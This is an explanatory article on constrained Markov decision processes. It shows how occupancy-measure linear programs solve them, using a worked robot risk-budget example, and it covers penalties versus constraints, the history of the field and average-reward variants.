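# Solving constrained Markov decision processes by linear and nonlinear programming

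## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. At each step the agent sees the current state, picks an action and collects a reward. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s for problems such as how much stock to order. It is now also used in robotics, telecommunications and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from trial and reward. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected amount of something else, such as fuel, delay or collision risk, within a stated bound.

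Because of these limits, dynamic programming, the standard method for MDPs, no longer applies directly, and linear programming largely replaces it.

### The model and its policies

A finite MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state s, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′, and a reward r(s, a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. If the first step has number 0, a reward at step t counts for γ^t times its face value, which keeps the infinite sum finite. The agent maximises the expectation of that sum. (Long-run average reward and undiscounted total reward are common alternatives.)

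One can read γ as an interest rate. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, mention another reading, in which γ describes a random lifetime. The process survives each step with probability γ, and the agent adds up what it collects before the end, without discounting. Both readings give the same expected total.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the most general case, the choice can depend on the whole history and can be random. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it is a list of probabilities π(a | s) that add up to 1 for each state. A deterministic policy is a stationary policy that assigns a single action to each state. Feinberg and Shwartz, in their *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*,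 warn that authors disagree on whether "stationary" excludes randomising. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, allows stationary policies to randomise, which is the convenient convention for constrained problems.

An agent gains nothing by remembering the history, because every policy has a Markov counterpart that produces each state-action pair with the same probability at each step. Piunovskiy and Zhang call this result the Derman–Strauch lemma. An ordinary discounted MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. Kallenberg notes that with constraints and discounting, a stationary policy still suffices, though it may have to randomise. Trying every deterministic policy is impractical in any case except for very small problems, since twenty states with two actions each already allow more than a million policies.

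### Adding the budget

A CMDP has, besides the reward, K cost functions c₁, …, c_K and K bounds d₁, …, d_K. The problem is to choose a policy π that

maximises E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to E[ Σ γ^t c_k(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K,

where the sums run over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and the expectations depend on π and on a fixed starting state or starting distribution. A policy that meets all K bounds is feasible, and an optimal policy is a feasible one that no other feasible policy beats. A requirement of the form "at least" fits too, after a change of sign. Feinberg and Shwartz treated this form, with one discounted reward and several discounted side criteria, in their 1996 paper *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*.

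Suppose a robot starts at a dock. At the dock it can wait, which leaves it there, or go, which takes it into a corridor. In the corridor it can drive slowly or fast, and either action returns it to the dock in one step.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Wait | Dock | 0 | 0 |
| Dock | Go | Corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | Slow | Dock | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor | Fast | Dock | 3 | 1 |

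The discount factor is 1/2, and the expected discounted risk may be at most 1/3. Every move is deterministic, so any randomness in the example comes from the policy. If we interpret discounting as a random lifetime, the battery fails with probability 1/2 after every step, and the risk limit allows an average of one fast drive per three missions.

A robot that always goes is in the corridor at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and these visits have a total discounted weight of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. If it always drives slowly, it earns 2/3 at no risk. If it always drives fast, it earns 2, but its risk is 2/3, twice the budget. A policy that is Markov but not stationary waits at step 0, then always goes and always drives fast. Its corridor visits fall on steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, with a total discounted weight of 1/3, so its risk is 1/3, exactly the budget, and it earns 1. The question is whether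 any policy within the budget earns more than 1, and if so, which earns the most.

The bound applies only to the average over runs, so a single run can exceed it. A fast drive on the first trip adds 1/2 in discounted risk, which alone is more than the budget, but a policy that takes such a drive only some of the time can still be feasible. A guarantee for every run requires a different constraint.

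The starting point also matters. If the same robot starts in the corridor and always drives fast, its risk is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, double the figure from the dock. In an ordinary MDP one policy can be best from every state at once, but Kallenberg points out that such a policy does not exist in general under constraints. The definition therefore fixes the starting point.

Dynamic programming also has difficulty here. It finds the best action in a state from the values of the states that may follow, assuming that the best way to continue does not depend on how the agent arrived. But whether the robot may drive fast now depends on how often its policy drives fast at other times, which the state "corridor" does not record. Feinberg and Shwartz conclude that dynamic programming usually cannot solve constrained problems directly, although indirect methods exist, and that linear and convex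 programming are more natural tools.

### Linear, integer and nonlinear programs

A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding real numbers x₁, …, x_n that maximise or minimise a weighted sum of those numbers, subject to linear equations and inequalities. The points that satisfy these constraints form the feasible region, a flat-sided body called a polyhedron. Kallenberg (1983) states in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* that, when the variables must be nonnegative, either no feasible point exists, the objective can improve without limit, or there is an optimum at one or more corners of the region. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, therefore searches for an optimum by moving from corner to corner.

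A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables can represent choices, such as 1 if a policy uses an action and 0 if it does not. Requiring whole numbers can make the optimal value worse, and rounding the LP's solution does not recover the loss. Suppose we maximize x + y, where x and y lie between 0 and 1 and 2x + 2y is at most 3. The LP's maximum is 3/2, reached for example at x = 1 and y = 1/2. If x and y must be whole numbers, the maximum is 1, since rounding y up to 1 breaks the constraint.

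A nonlinear program (NLP) has nonlinear terms in its objective or constraints. For decision processes, these are mostly products of two unknowns, such as the probability of an action multiplied by the frequency of a state. The equation x(1 − x) = 0 has only the solutions 0 and 1, so a nonlinear program can represent any yes-or-no variable of an integer program. General nonlinear programs are therefore at least as hard to solve as integer programs with such variables.

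Whether a case is easy or hard depends mostly on convexity, and much less on the presence of curves. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The feasible region of every LP is convex. The region xy ≤ 1 with positive x and y is not, because it contains the points (4, 1/4) and (1/4, 4) but not their midpoint, where the product is about 4.5. The two-point set {0, 1} is not convex either. When the region is convex and the objective is linear (or, more generally, concave for maximisation and convex for minimisation), every local optimum is a global one, so a solver that finds no improvement nearby can stop. Without convexity, a much better solution may exist elsewhere.

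Complexity theory defines "easy" and "hard" more precisely. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs have such an algorithm. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Integer programming is NP-hard, and most researchers expect that no general polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems. Polynomial time and NP-hardness both concern the worst case. The usual versions of the simplex method can take exponentially many steps on contrived inputs but are quick on most practical ones, and solvers often finish large integer programs whose structure suits them.

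### Why a budget is not a penalty

Replacing the constraint with a penalty, by maximising reward minus λ times risk for a hand-chosen weight λ, gives an ordinary MDP, but the resulting policy may exceed the risk budget or leave it unused. In the robot example, a fast drive is then worth 3 − λ and a slow one 1. The best policy always drives fast when λ is below 2, which uses twice the budget, and always drives slowly when λ is above 2, which uses none of it. At λ = 2, all policies that never wait tie at 2/3, so a policy that keeps to the budget scores the same as one that uses twice as much.

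Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper about deep learning, work out when a fixed weight can replace a constraint. In a convex problem, a right weight exists under mild conditions. It is the Lagrange multiplier, or dual price, which is the rate at which the best achievable objective changes as the bound loosens. With that weight, the constrained optimum also optimises the penalised objective, and it is the only point that does if the original objective is strictly convex. A CMDP is convex when written in suitable variables, but its objective is linear and so not strictly convex. At the robot's right weight of 2, other policies therefore optimise the penalised objective too.

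Without convexity, there may be no penalty weight that gives the constrained optimum. Ramirez and colleagues minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x being at most some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. Penalising sin x with a weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the constraint. A weight above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes the objective worse than necessary. At a weight of exactly 1 the two end points tie, so no weight gives the solution between them. CMDPs that forbid randomising can fail in the same way, because their achievable combinations of reward and cost are isolated points.

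Weights are also harder to use in practice than bounds. A bound of 1/3 is in the units of risk, and anyone can check whether a policy satisfies it, but nobody can tell what risk a weight will produce until they have solved the problem with it. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, the aim was to remove half of a neural network's parameters, and a bisection search over weights took seven training runs. They report that a constrained method can do it in one.

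Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, study goals that are convex functions of how often a policy visits each state and action, a class that includes CMDPs. They show that a single reward function that stays fixed over time cannot express these goals. Csaba Szepesvári, in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), argues that the problems people want to solve are more often than not easiest to state with several objectives. A penalty is still the right model when there is a real exchange rate, such as a known repair bill for each collision, because the weight is then part of the problem. Ramirez and colleagues likewise object to penalties only when a requirement is not negotiable.

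### Early history

Feinberg and Shwartz date the systematic study of MDPs to Ronald Howard's 1960 book. They add that many experts count Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games as the first study of MDPs, since a stochastic game with one player is an MDP. Linear programs for MDPs also appeared in 1960. Kallenberg credits d'Epenoux with the discounted case, and De Ghellinck and Manne with versions for average reward.

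Manne (1959), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, took as unknowns the joint probabilities of finding the system in state i and making decision j. The later journal version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, illustrated the method with inventory control and suggested that it might be an efficient alternative to dynamic programming. D'Epenoux also studied inventories, in a paper published in English in 1963 as *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre write in *The Linear Programming Approach* that the first papers merely rephrased the optimality equations of dynamic programming. That doesn't fit Manne's own summary well, since the unknowns there are already the joint probabilities.

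Cyrus Derman derived optimal control rules by solving linear programs in *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962). Kallenberg regards a chapter of Derman's 1970 book, on state-action frequencies and problems with constraints, as the starting point for CMDPs. In 1972, Derman and Arthur Veinott's *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* removed an assumption from the average-cost theory, that no deterministic policy can lead the process into more than one set of states that it never leaves.

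Kallenberg began work on the subject as a doctoral student in Leiden in 1976, after reading in Derman's book that one case still lacked a satisfactory treatment. In the 1983 monograph that grew out of the thesis, Kallenberg reported knowing of no technique other than linear programming for MDPs with additional constraints. Learning algorithms that adjust the multipliers as they run now handle such problems too. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, brought the theory together in one book, with engineering systems in mind where a single controller must hold down delays and losses while keeping throughput high. Altman derives a linear program using the occupation measure, or occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state.

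## How does a policy become a set of linear equations and inequalities?

A mathematical program for finding a policy is nonlinear if its unknowns are the policy's action probabilities, which are the obvious choice. The probabilities must be nonnegative and add up to 1 in each state, and both conditions are linear. But the reward depends on which states the policy leads the process to, so the program also needs equations that relate the probabilities to the reward, and those equations are not linear.

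### Action probabilities as unknowns

Let v(s) be the expected discounted reward that a stationary policy π collects from state s onwards. These values satisfy the policy-evaluation equations

v(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ] for every state s.

The value of a state is the average reward for the next action plus the average discounted value of the next state. For a fixed policy, this gives a linear system with one equation per state. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that the system has exactly one solution. If there were two, then at the state where they differ most, the difference would equal the discount factor γ times an average of the differences at the next states, so it would be at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the difference must be zero.

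A planner searching for a policy knows neither π(a | s) nor v(s′), and the equations multiply the two. Such constraints are called bilinear because they are linear in either group of unknowns when the other is fixed. Each cost needs its own values and equations, so a problem with K costs has K + 1 unknown values per state in addition to the action probabilities.

In the robot example, let p be the chance of going when the robot is at the dock and q the chance of driving fast when it is in the corridor. A corridor visit earns 1 − q + 3q = 1 + 2q on average, so

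v(dock) = ½ (1 − p) v(dock) + ½ p v(corridor),

v(corridor) = 1 + 2q + ½ v(dock).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 2p(1 + 2q)/(2 + p) as the reward from the dock. The same calculation for risk gives 2pq/(2 + p).

That leaves only two unknowns, but the problem is not convex in them. The policies (p, q) = (1, 1/2) and (2/5, 1) both have a risk of 1/3, which meets the risk budget, while the policy halfway between them, (7/10, 3/4), has a risk of 7/18, which exceeds the budget. The reward is not concave either, since it is 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 1) but 0.8 at their midpoint, which is less than the average of 1.

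One could still solve a problem this small by drawing it. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that in longer problems, the reward contains products of more and more action probabilities. Grand-Clément also gives an example in which even the set of optimal policies is not convex. From the start, action 1 leads to a left-hand room and action 2 to a right-hand room. Action 1 then wins on the left and loses on the right, and action 2 does the opposite. Always taking action 1 wins, and so does always taking action 2, but a policy that chooses between them at random in every room loses half the time. Grand-Clément knows of no linear program that has the action probabilities as its variables.

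Deep reinforcement learning mostly works directly with the policy, represented by a neural network's parameters. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes the map from those parameters to the resulting behaviour as highly non-convex, which is why such methods search for local improvements and end at a local optimum.

### Discounted visits as unknowns

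The way out is to choose different unknowns. For each state s and action a, let

x(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The occupancy measure x(s, a), sometimes called the state-action frequency, is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. If the discount factor γ is the chance that a robot's battery survives each step, x(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s before the battery fails.

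The reward is linear in these numbers. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and one can group the steps by which state and action occur in them, so

E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] = Σ_{s,a} r(s, a) x(s, a).

The same holds for every cost with the same discount factor. The weights r(s, a) and c_k(s, a) are given by the model, so no unknowns are multiplied together.

Not every table of nonnegative numbers is possible, however. The robot cannot visit the corridor more often than it sets out from the dock. To find the exact conditions, take any state s′ and add up its visits over all actions:

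Σ_a x(s′, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s′).

The term for t = 0 is the probability of starting in s′, written μ(s′). At any later step t + 1, the process is in s′ only if at step t it was in some state s, took some action a and moved from there to s′, so

Pr(s_{t+1} = s′) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Multiply both sides by γ^{t+1} and sum over t. One factor of γ stays outside, and the rest of the sum on the right is x(s, a) by definition. The result is

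Σ_a x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′.

These are the flow constraints, which require the visits to a state to equal its initial visits plus its discounted arrivals. They are linear because μ, γ and P are known. The derivation makes no assumption about how the policy picks its actions, so a randomized policy that depends on the whole history satisfies the same equations as a stationary one.

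Adding the flow constraints over all states shows that the sum of all x(s, a) equals 1 plus γ times that same sum, so it is 1/(1 − γ). For the robot, the sum is 2. Because the x(s, a) are nonnegative and have a fixed sum, the feasible region is bounded.

Many authors multiply x by 1 − γ, so that the numbers add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. The cost bounds must then be multiplied by 1 − γ too. The lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) define scaled frequencies but then add a budget on the unscaled cost without scaling the bound. For the robot, the correct scaled bound is 1/6. Keeping 1/3 would allow a true risk of 2/3, which is the risk of always driving fast, so the budget would have no effect.

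### From visits back to a policy

Every policy thus gives an x that satisfies the flow constraints. The change of variables is useful only if the converse also holds, because otherwise a solver could return a table of visits that no policy produces.

Take any nonnegative x that satisfies the flow constraints, and let y(s) = Σ_a x(s, a) be the total for state s. Define a stationary policy by

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / y(s) wherever y(s) > 0,

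and choose the actions arbitrarily wherever y(s) = 0. In both cases x(s, a) = π(a | s) y(s), because a total of zero means that every x(s, a) in that state is zero. Putting this into the flow constraints gives

y(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_s P_π(s′ | s) y(s),

where P_π(s′ | s) is the probability that the policy π moves the process from s to s′ in one step.

We still need to show that π visits each state y(s) times. Let z(s) be its true discounted number of visits. By the derivation above, z satisfies the same equations as y, so the difference y − z satisfies them without the term μ. If we take absolute values and add over all states, the total absolute difference is at most γ times itself, because the transition probabilities out of each state sum to 1. Since γ < 1, the total is zero. Hence y = z, and the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s is π(a | s) y(s) = x(s, a).

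The result is standard. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) quotes it from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) prove it in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* using a matrix property called diagonal dominance, but their proof divides by y(s) without handling the case y(s) = 0. *Linear Programming Methods* avoids this case in its main theorem by giving every state a positive starting probability. Grand-Clément makes the policy choose uniformly among the actions in any state where y(s) = 0.

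If y(s′) = 0, any choice of actions in s′ works. The left side of the flow constraint for s′ is zero and no term on the right is negative, so every term on the right is also zero. This means that the process does not start in s′ and that no action the policy uses can lead there. For example, a robot that always waits has x(dock, wait) = 2 and zeros elsewhere, and any value of q fits.

Choosing q arbitrarily is safe only if the robot starts where the model assumes. If someone places the waiting robot in the corridor and q happened to be set to 1, the robot immediately drives fast and incurs a risk of 1, three times the budget.

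### The linear program and the robot's best policy

The constrained problem now reads as follows:

maximise Σ_{s,a} r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σ_a x(s′, a) − γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) = μ(s′) for every state s′,

Σ_{s,a} c_k(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K,

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

The system has one variable for each state-action pair, one equation for each state and one inequality for each budget, plus the requirement that no variable is negative. A model with 20 states, two actions in each state and one budget has 40 variables, 20 equations and one budget inequality.

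The program is similar when the process runs for a fixed number of steps H. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses a separate variable for each state, action and step, with flow constraints that link each step to the one before. With S states and A actions, the program has S × A × H variables, and the resulting policy may act differently at different steps.

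For the robot, the program is to maximise

x(corridor, slow) + 3 x(corridor, fast)

subject to

x(dock, wait) + x(dock, go) = 1 + ½ [ x(dock, wait) + x(corridor, slow) + x(corridor, fast) ],

x(corridor, slow) + x(corridor, fast) = ½ x(dock, go),

x(corridor, fast) ≤ 1/3,

with all four variables nonnegative.

The four variables add up to 2, and the corridor visits total half of x(dock, go), so x(dock, wait) + (3/2) x(dock, go) = 2. Therefore x(dock, go) is at most 4/3, which it reaches only if the robot never waits, and the corridor visits total at most 2/3.

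Now write the reward as the total number of corridor visits plus 2 x(corridor, fast). The visits contribute at most 2/3, and because of the budget the fast drives contribute at most another 2/3, so no policy can earn more than 4/3. To reach 4/3, both limits must hold with equality:

| Variable | Optimal value |
|---|---|
| x(dock, wait) | 0 |
| x(dock, go) | 4/3 |
| x(corridor, slow) | 1/3 |
| x(corridor, fast) | 1/3 |

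Dividing by the totals gives the policy. The robot always goes (p = 1), and in the corridor it drives fast with probability q = (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. The direct formulas also give a reward of 4/3 and a risk of 1/3. The previous section's policy of waiting once and then always driving fast also uses the whole budget but earns only 1. Without the budget, x(corridor, fast) could rise to 2/3, and the reward would be 2.

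The starting distribution μ appears on the right-hand side of the flow constraints, so a change in μ means solving the CMDP again. For cases where that is impractical, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the old solution to derive upper bounds on the new optimal value.

If the robot starts in the corridor with the same budget of 1/3, its corridor visits add up to 4/3, and the same argument gives an optimal q of 1/4. The policy that was optimal from the dock, with q = 1/2, would have a risk of 2/3 from the corridor, which is twice the budget.

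### Why stationary policies are enough

The two directions of the correspondence together prove that memory gives no advantage in a discounted CMDP. Any policy that stays within the budgets, however complicated, has visits x that satisfy the flow constraints, and the stationary policy recovered from x has the same visits. Reward and costs depend only on x, so they are the same for both policies. If any policy is feasible, the linear program's feasible region is nonempty and bounded, so the program has an optimal solution, which gives an optimal stationary policy.

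For example, a robot that waits at step 0 and then always goes and drives fast has visits x(dock, wait) = 1, x(dock, go) = 2/3, x(corridor, slow) = 0 and x(corridor, fast) = 1/3. Dividing x(dock, go) by the total for the dock gives p = (2/3)/(5/3) = 2/5, and dividing x(corridor, fast) by the total for the corridor gives q = 1. A robot that ignores the step number, goes with probability 2/5 whenever it is at the dock, and always drives fast has the same expected reward and risk.

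Syed and colleagues apply the result to mixed policies, in which the agent draws one of several stationary policies at the start and follows it from then on. The mixed policy's visits are the weighted average of the stationary policies' visits. An average of solutions to the flow constraints is also a solution, so a single stationary policy can replace the mixture.

Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the start to choose between (1, 1/2) and (2/5, 1), the two policies from earlier that use the whole budget. Averaging their visits and dividing by the totals gives p = 2/3 and q = 2/3, with a risk of 1/3 and a reward of 7/6, the mean of 4/3 and 1. Averaging the action probabilities gave (7/10, 3/4), which exceeded the budget. That average gives both policies equal weight in the corridor, although one of them is there twice as often as the other. Averaging the visits weights each policy by how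 often it is there.

The equivalence holds only for expected totals. The robot that waits once incurs a risk of exactly 1/3 on every run. Its stationary counterpart sometimes goes immediately, incurring a risk of 1/2 by the end of step 1, and sometimes waits for a long time and incurs very little. A planner who cares about single runs therefore cannot swap one policy for the other.

Similar results hold for infinite models. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that stationary policies are optimal when states and actions are countable, and obtains a linear program with countably many variables, which then needs finite approximations. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* covers countably many states with compact action sets. For more general state spaces, including continuous ones, *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with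 Borel state spaces* (2018) shows that every policy has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure, and credits the proof to a 1988 paper by Vivek Borkar on countable models.

### Why dynamic programming does not take a budget

An MDP without budgets has another linear program, with the values of the states as its unknowns. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets v(s) equal to the largest of r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) over all actions a. One replaces the maximum by a set of inequalities:

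minimise Σ_s v(s)

subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a.

Any v that satisfies these inequalities is at least as large as the optimal values in every state, so the minimum is the optimal value function itself. This program has one variable per state and one row per state-action pair, the reverse of the program for visits. (If the objective weights each v(s) by μ(s), the two programs are each other's duals.)

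For the robot without a budget, the solution is v(dock) = 2 and v(corridor) = 4. The inequalities for "go" and "fast" hold with equality, so these are the optimal actions.

If the starting distribution is used as weights and some states have weight zero, a solver can return a value that is too high in one of those states. In a five-state example from Grand-Clément, a policy derived from such values may earn 1/4, although 1/2 is possible.

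A risk budget has no place in this program. It limits how often the policy drives fast, and no variable counts that.

Dynamic programming solves the Bellman equation step by step, but Efroni and colleagues warn that under constraints one can neither work backwards from the last step nor pick the best action state by state. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that this difficulty can be unavoidable. When a process can end up in different groups of states that it never leaves, and the limits apply to expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may continue from some state in a way that is not optimal for a process starting there. This problem does not arise when the limits apply to each individual run.

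Dynamic programming works again if the state also records the remaining budget. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, does this for a budget that no run may exceed, with an infinite penalty for exceeding it. Each step subtracts the cost just incurred from the remaining budget and divides the result by the discount factor, to express it in the units of the next step.

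The robot starts with an allowance of 1/3, which doubles with every step that carries no risk. Driving fast uses 1, but the robot has only 2/3 if it reaches the corridor at step 1, so it must drive slowly there or wait at the dock first. Under such a limit it can earn at most 1, compared with 4/3 when only the average has to stay within the budget.

A budget on average spending needs a more complex state, because the agent may plan to spend more in some futures than in others. Piunovskiy describes two constructions. In one, by Richard Chen and Gilmer Blankenship, the agent chooses an action and a new allowance for each possible next state. In the other, by Piunovskiy and Mao, the state consists of the remaining expected allowance and a probability distribution over the original states, and an action is a rule that sets the probability of each original action in every original state.

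In the robot's case, the expected allowance grows from 1/3 at the dock to 2/3 in the corridor. Driving fast with probability 1/2 uses 1/2 in expectation, which leaves 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. This equals 1/3 in the units of the next step, when the robot is back at the dock. The allowance therefore returns to its starting value after every trip, so the robot can use the same q each time.

These methods can find every optimal Markov policy, including those that vary with time, and there may be many. For example, the robot also earns 4/3 if it drives fast with probability 2/3 on its first trip and always slowly afterwards. The drawback is that the allowance is continuous, so the two states become infinitely many, whereas the linear program for the same problem has only four variables.

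## Which objectives and requirements stay linear?

The linear program works for any objective or limit that can be written as an expected sum, with a known amount added each time the policy takes a given action in a given state. Discounted totals have this form. A cap on the probability of an accident takes this form only if the state records a little more of the history, which makes the program larger.

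### Finite horizons and undiscounted totals

The finite-horizon program needs no discounting because its sums are finite. It has separate variables for each step, so each step can be weighted separately, and the reward and the costs can have different discount factors. The infinite-horizon program requires the same discount factor for both, because two factors would weight the same visits differently and a single table x(s, a) does not determine both totals.

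Without a fixed horizon or a discount factor, the flow constraints become

Σ_a x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′.

For the robot, these equations have no solution. Adding them up shows that the total number of visits equals itself plus 1, because the robot never stops and its visits are infinite. An undiscounted total therefore needs an end state, which the program leaves out of the equations, and the process must reach it after a finite expected number of steps. For example, we can model the random battery life by dropping the discount factor and adding a state "battery dead" that every action leads to with probability 1/2. The other transition probabilities halve, so the equations for the dock and the corridor are the same as before.

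If part of the model has no way out, the equations can have solutions that no policy produces. Suppose the model also contains a storeroom that the robot cannot reach, with a single action that stays there. Its flow constraint is x = x, which holds for any number, so a reward in the storeroom makes the program's objective unbounded. With discounting, the constraint would be x = γx, which forces x to be 0. *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) gives technical conditions under which the program's optimal value, if an optimal solution exists, is still the true optimum and some stationary policy, possibly randomised, achieves it.

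### Long-run averages

Some processes have no natural end and no reason to favour early steps. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, give the example of a wireless transmitter that should use as little power as possible while keeping its average queue short. Here x(s, a) is the long-run fraction of steps at which the process is in state s and the policy takes action a. The program is to

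maximise Σ_{s,a} r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σ_a x(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′,

Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) = 1,

Σ_{s,a} c_k(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K,

with all variables nonnegative. Dividing by the state totals gives a stationary policy, as in the discounted case.

The starting distribution no longer appears. This is correct if the MDP is unichain, which means that under any given stationary policy, the process ends up in the same set of states wherever it starts and keeps returning to all of them. This set is called the policy's recurrent class, and it can differ between policies. The robot's MDP is unichain because a robot that sometimes goes keeps returning to both states, and a robot that never goes ends up at the dock.

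Suppose the robot's average risk per step can be at most 1/6, which is the budget of 1/3 rescaled so that the visits add up to 1. Under the best policy, the robot never waits, so it spends half its steps in the corridor. It can drive fast on 1/6 of all steps, which is a third of its corridor visits, so q = 1/3 and it earns 5/6 per step. Under discounting, the best q was 1/2 because the robot starts at the dock and early steps count for more. The corridor therefore had only a third of the total weight, and the same budget covered a larger share of the drives.

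Checking whether an MDP is unichain is NP-complete in general, as Kallenberg notes, though many models are unichain for obvious reasons. In models that are not unichain, the policy can influence which recurrent class the process ends up in, and stationary policies may not suffice.

A two-state example shows this. Suppose a robot is on site, where it can stay or leave. Staying earns 1 per step and costs 1 per step in wear. Leaving is permanent, and afterwards the robot earns nothing and costs nothing. A stationary policy that leaves with any positive probability per step is certain to leave eventually, so its long-run average cost is 0. A policy that never leaves has an average cost of 1. If the average cost may be at most 1/2, the best stationary policy therefore earns an average of 0. But a robot that tosses a fair coin once, at the start, to decide whether to leave or stay forever has an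 expected average cost of 1/2 and earns an expected average of 1/2.

Discounting hides the problem but does not quite remove it. With discount factor γ, a robot following a stationary policy spends half its discounted time on site if it leaves with probability (1 − γ)/γ per step. This probability is about 1% for γ = 0.99 and approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. Under the limiting policy, the robot never leaves, and the average cost is 1.

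Hordijk and Kallenberg (1984), in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, show that in the general case an optimal policy is randomised and nonstationary, and give an algorithm for computing one. (*Constrained Markov Decision Chains* had already treated this case with Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, a method that splits a large linear program into smaller ones.) The program stays linear but needs a second set of nonnegative variables y(s, a). It replaces the requirement that the x(s, a) add up to 1 with

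Σ_a x(s′, a) + Σ_a y(s′, a) = μ(s′) + Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) y(s, a) for every state s′.

The right-hand side is the probability mass that starts in s′ or moves into it, and the left-hand side is the mass that settles there or moves on. The y variables thus connect where the process starts with where it ends up. For the robot on site, the equation is x(stay) + y(leave) = 1, and the optimum has x(stay) = y(leave) = 1/2.

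The difficult step is turning this solution into a policy. Dividing x(stay) by the total for the site gives a policy under which the robot always stays, at twice the permitted cost. The algorithm instead writes x as a weighted average of the frequencies of deterministic policies, here "stay" and "leave" with weight 1/2 each. It then constructs a Markov policy with the same state-action probabilities as this mixture at every step. Under this policy, the robot leaves with probability 1/2 at step 0 and never afterwards.

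Kallenberg calls the algorithm unattractive for practical problems because it has to list all deterministic policies. A stationary policy is sometimes optimal, and one can look for it by solving a further system of linear equations. In a three-state example, the stationary policy read directly from the solution earns 3/16, although the optimum is 1/4. Solving the extra system keeps the same x but gives different y variables, which yield a stationary policy that earns 1/4.

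Another option is to change the requirement. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, require the long-run average cost to stay below the limit with probability 1. In some classes of MDPs this is equivalent to a limit on the expected average, but in many it is stricter. Their later paper, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), shows that if any policy meets such a limit, some stationary policy comes as close to the best reward as desired. For the robot on site, this requirement rules out the coin toss, since half the runs have an average cost of 1, so the robot has to leave and earns 0.

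### Limits on the probability of an event

The expected number of times an event happens is linear in x. If the event can happen at most once, that expected number is also its probability. A limit on an event's probability therefore becomes linear once the state records whether the event has already happened.

The budget of 1/3 in the robot example limits the expected number of fast drives per battery life. A different requirement is that at most a third of missions include any fast drive. We can express this by adding a flag to the state that is "clean" until the first fast drive and "used" afterward. The robot then has four states and eight variables. A fast drive in the clean corridor can happen only once per mission, so the probability of ever driving fast equals the variable x for that state and action.

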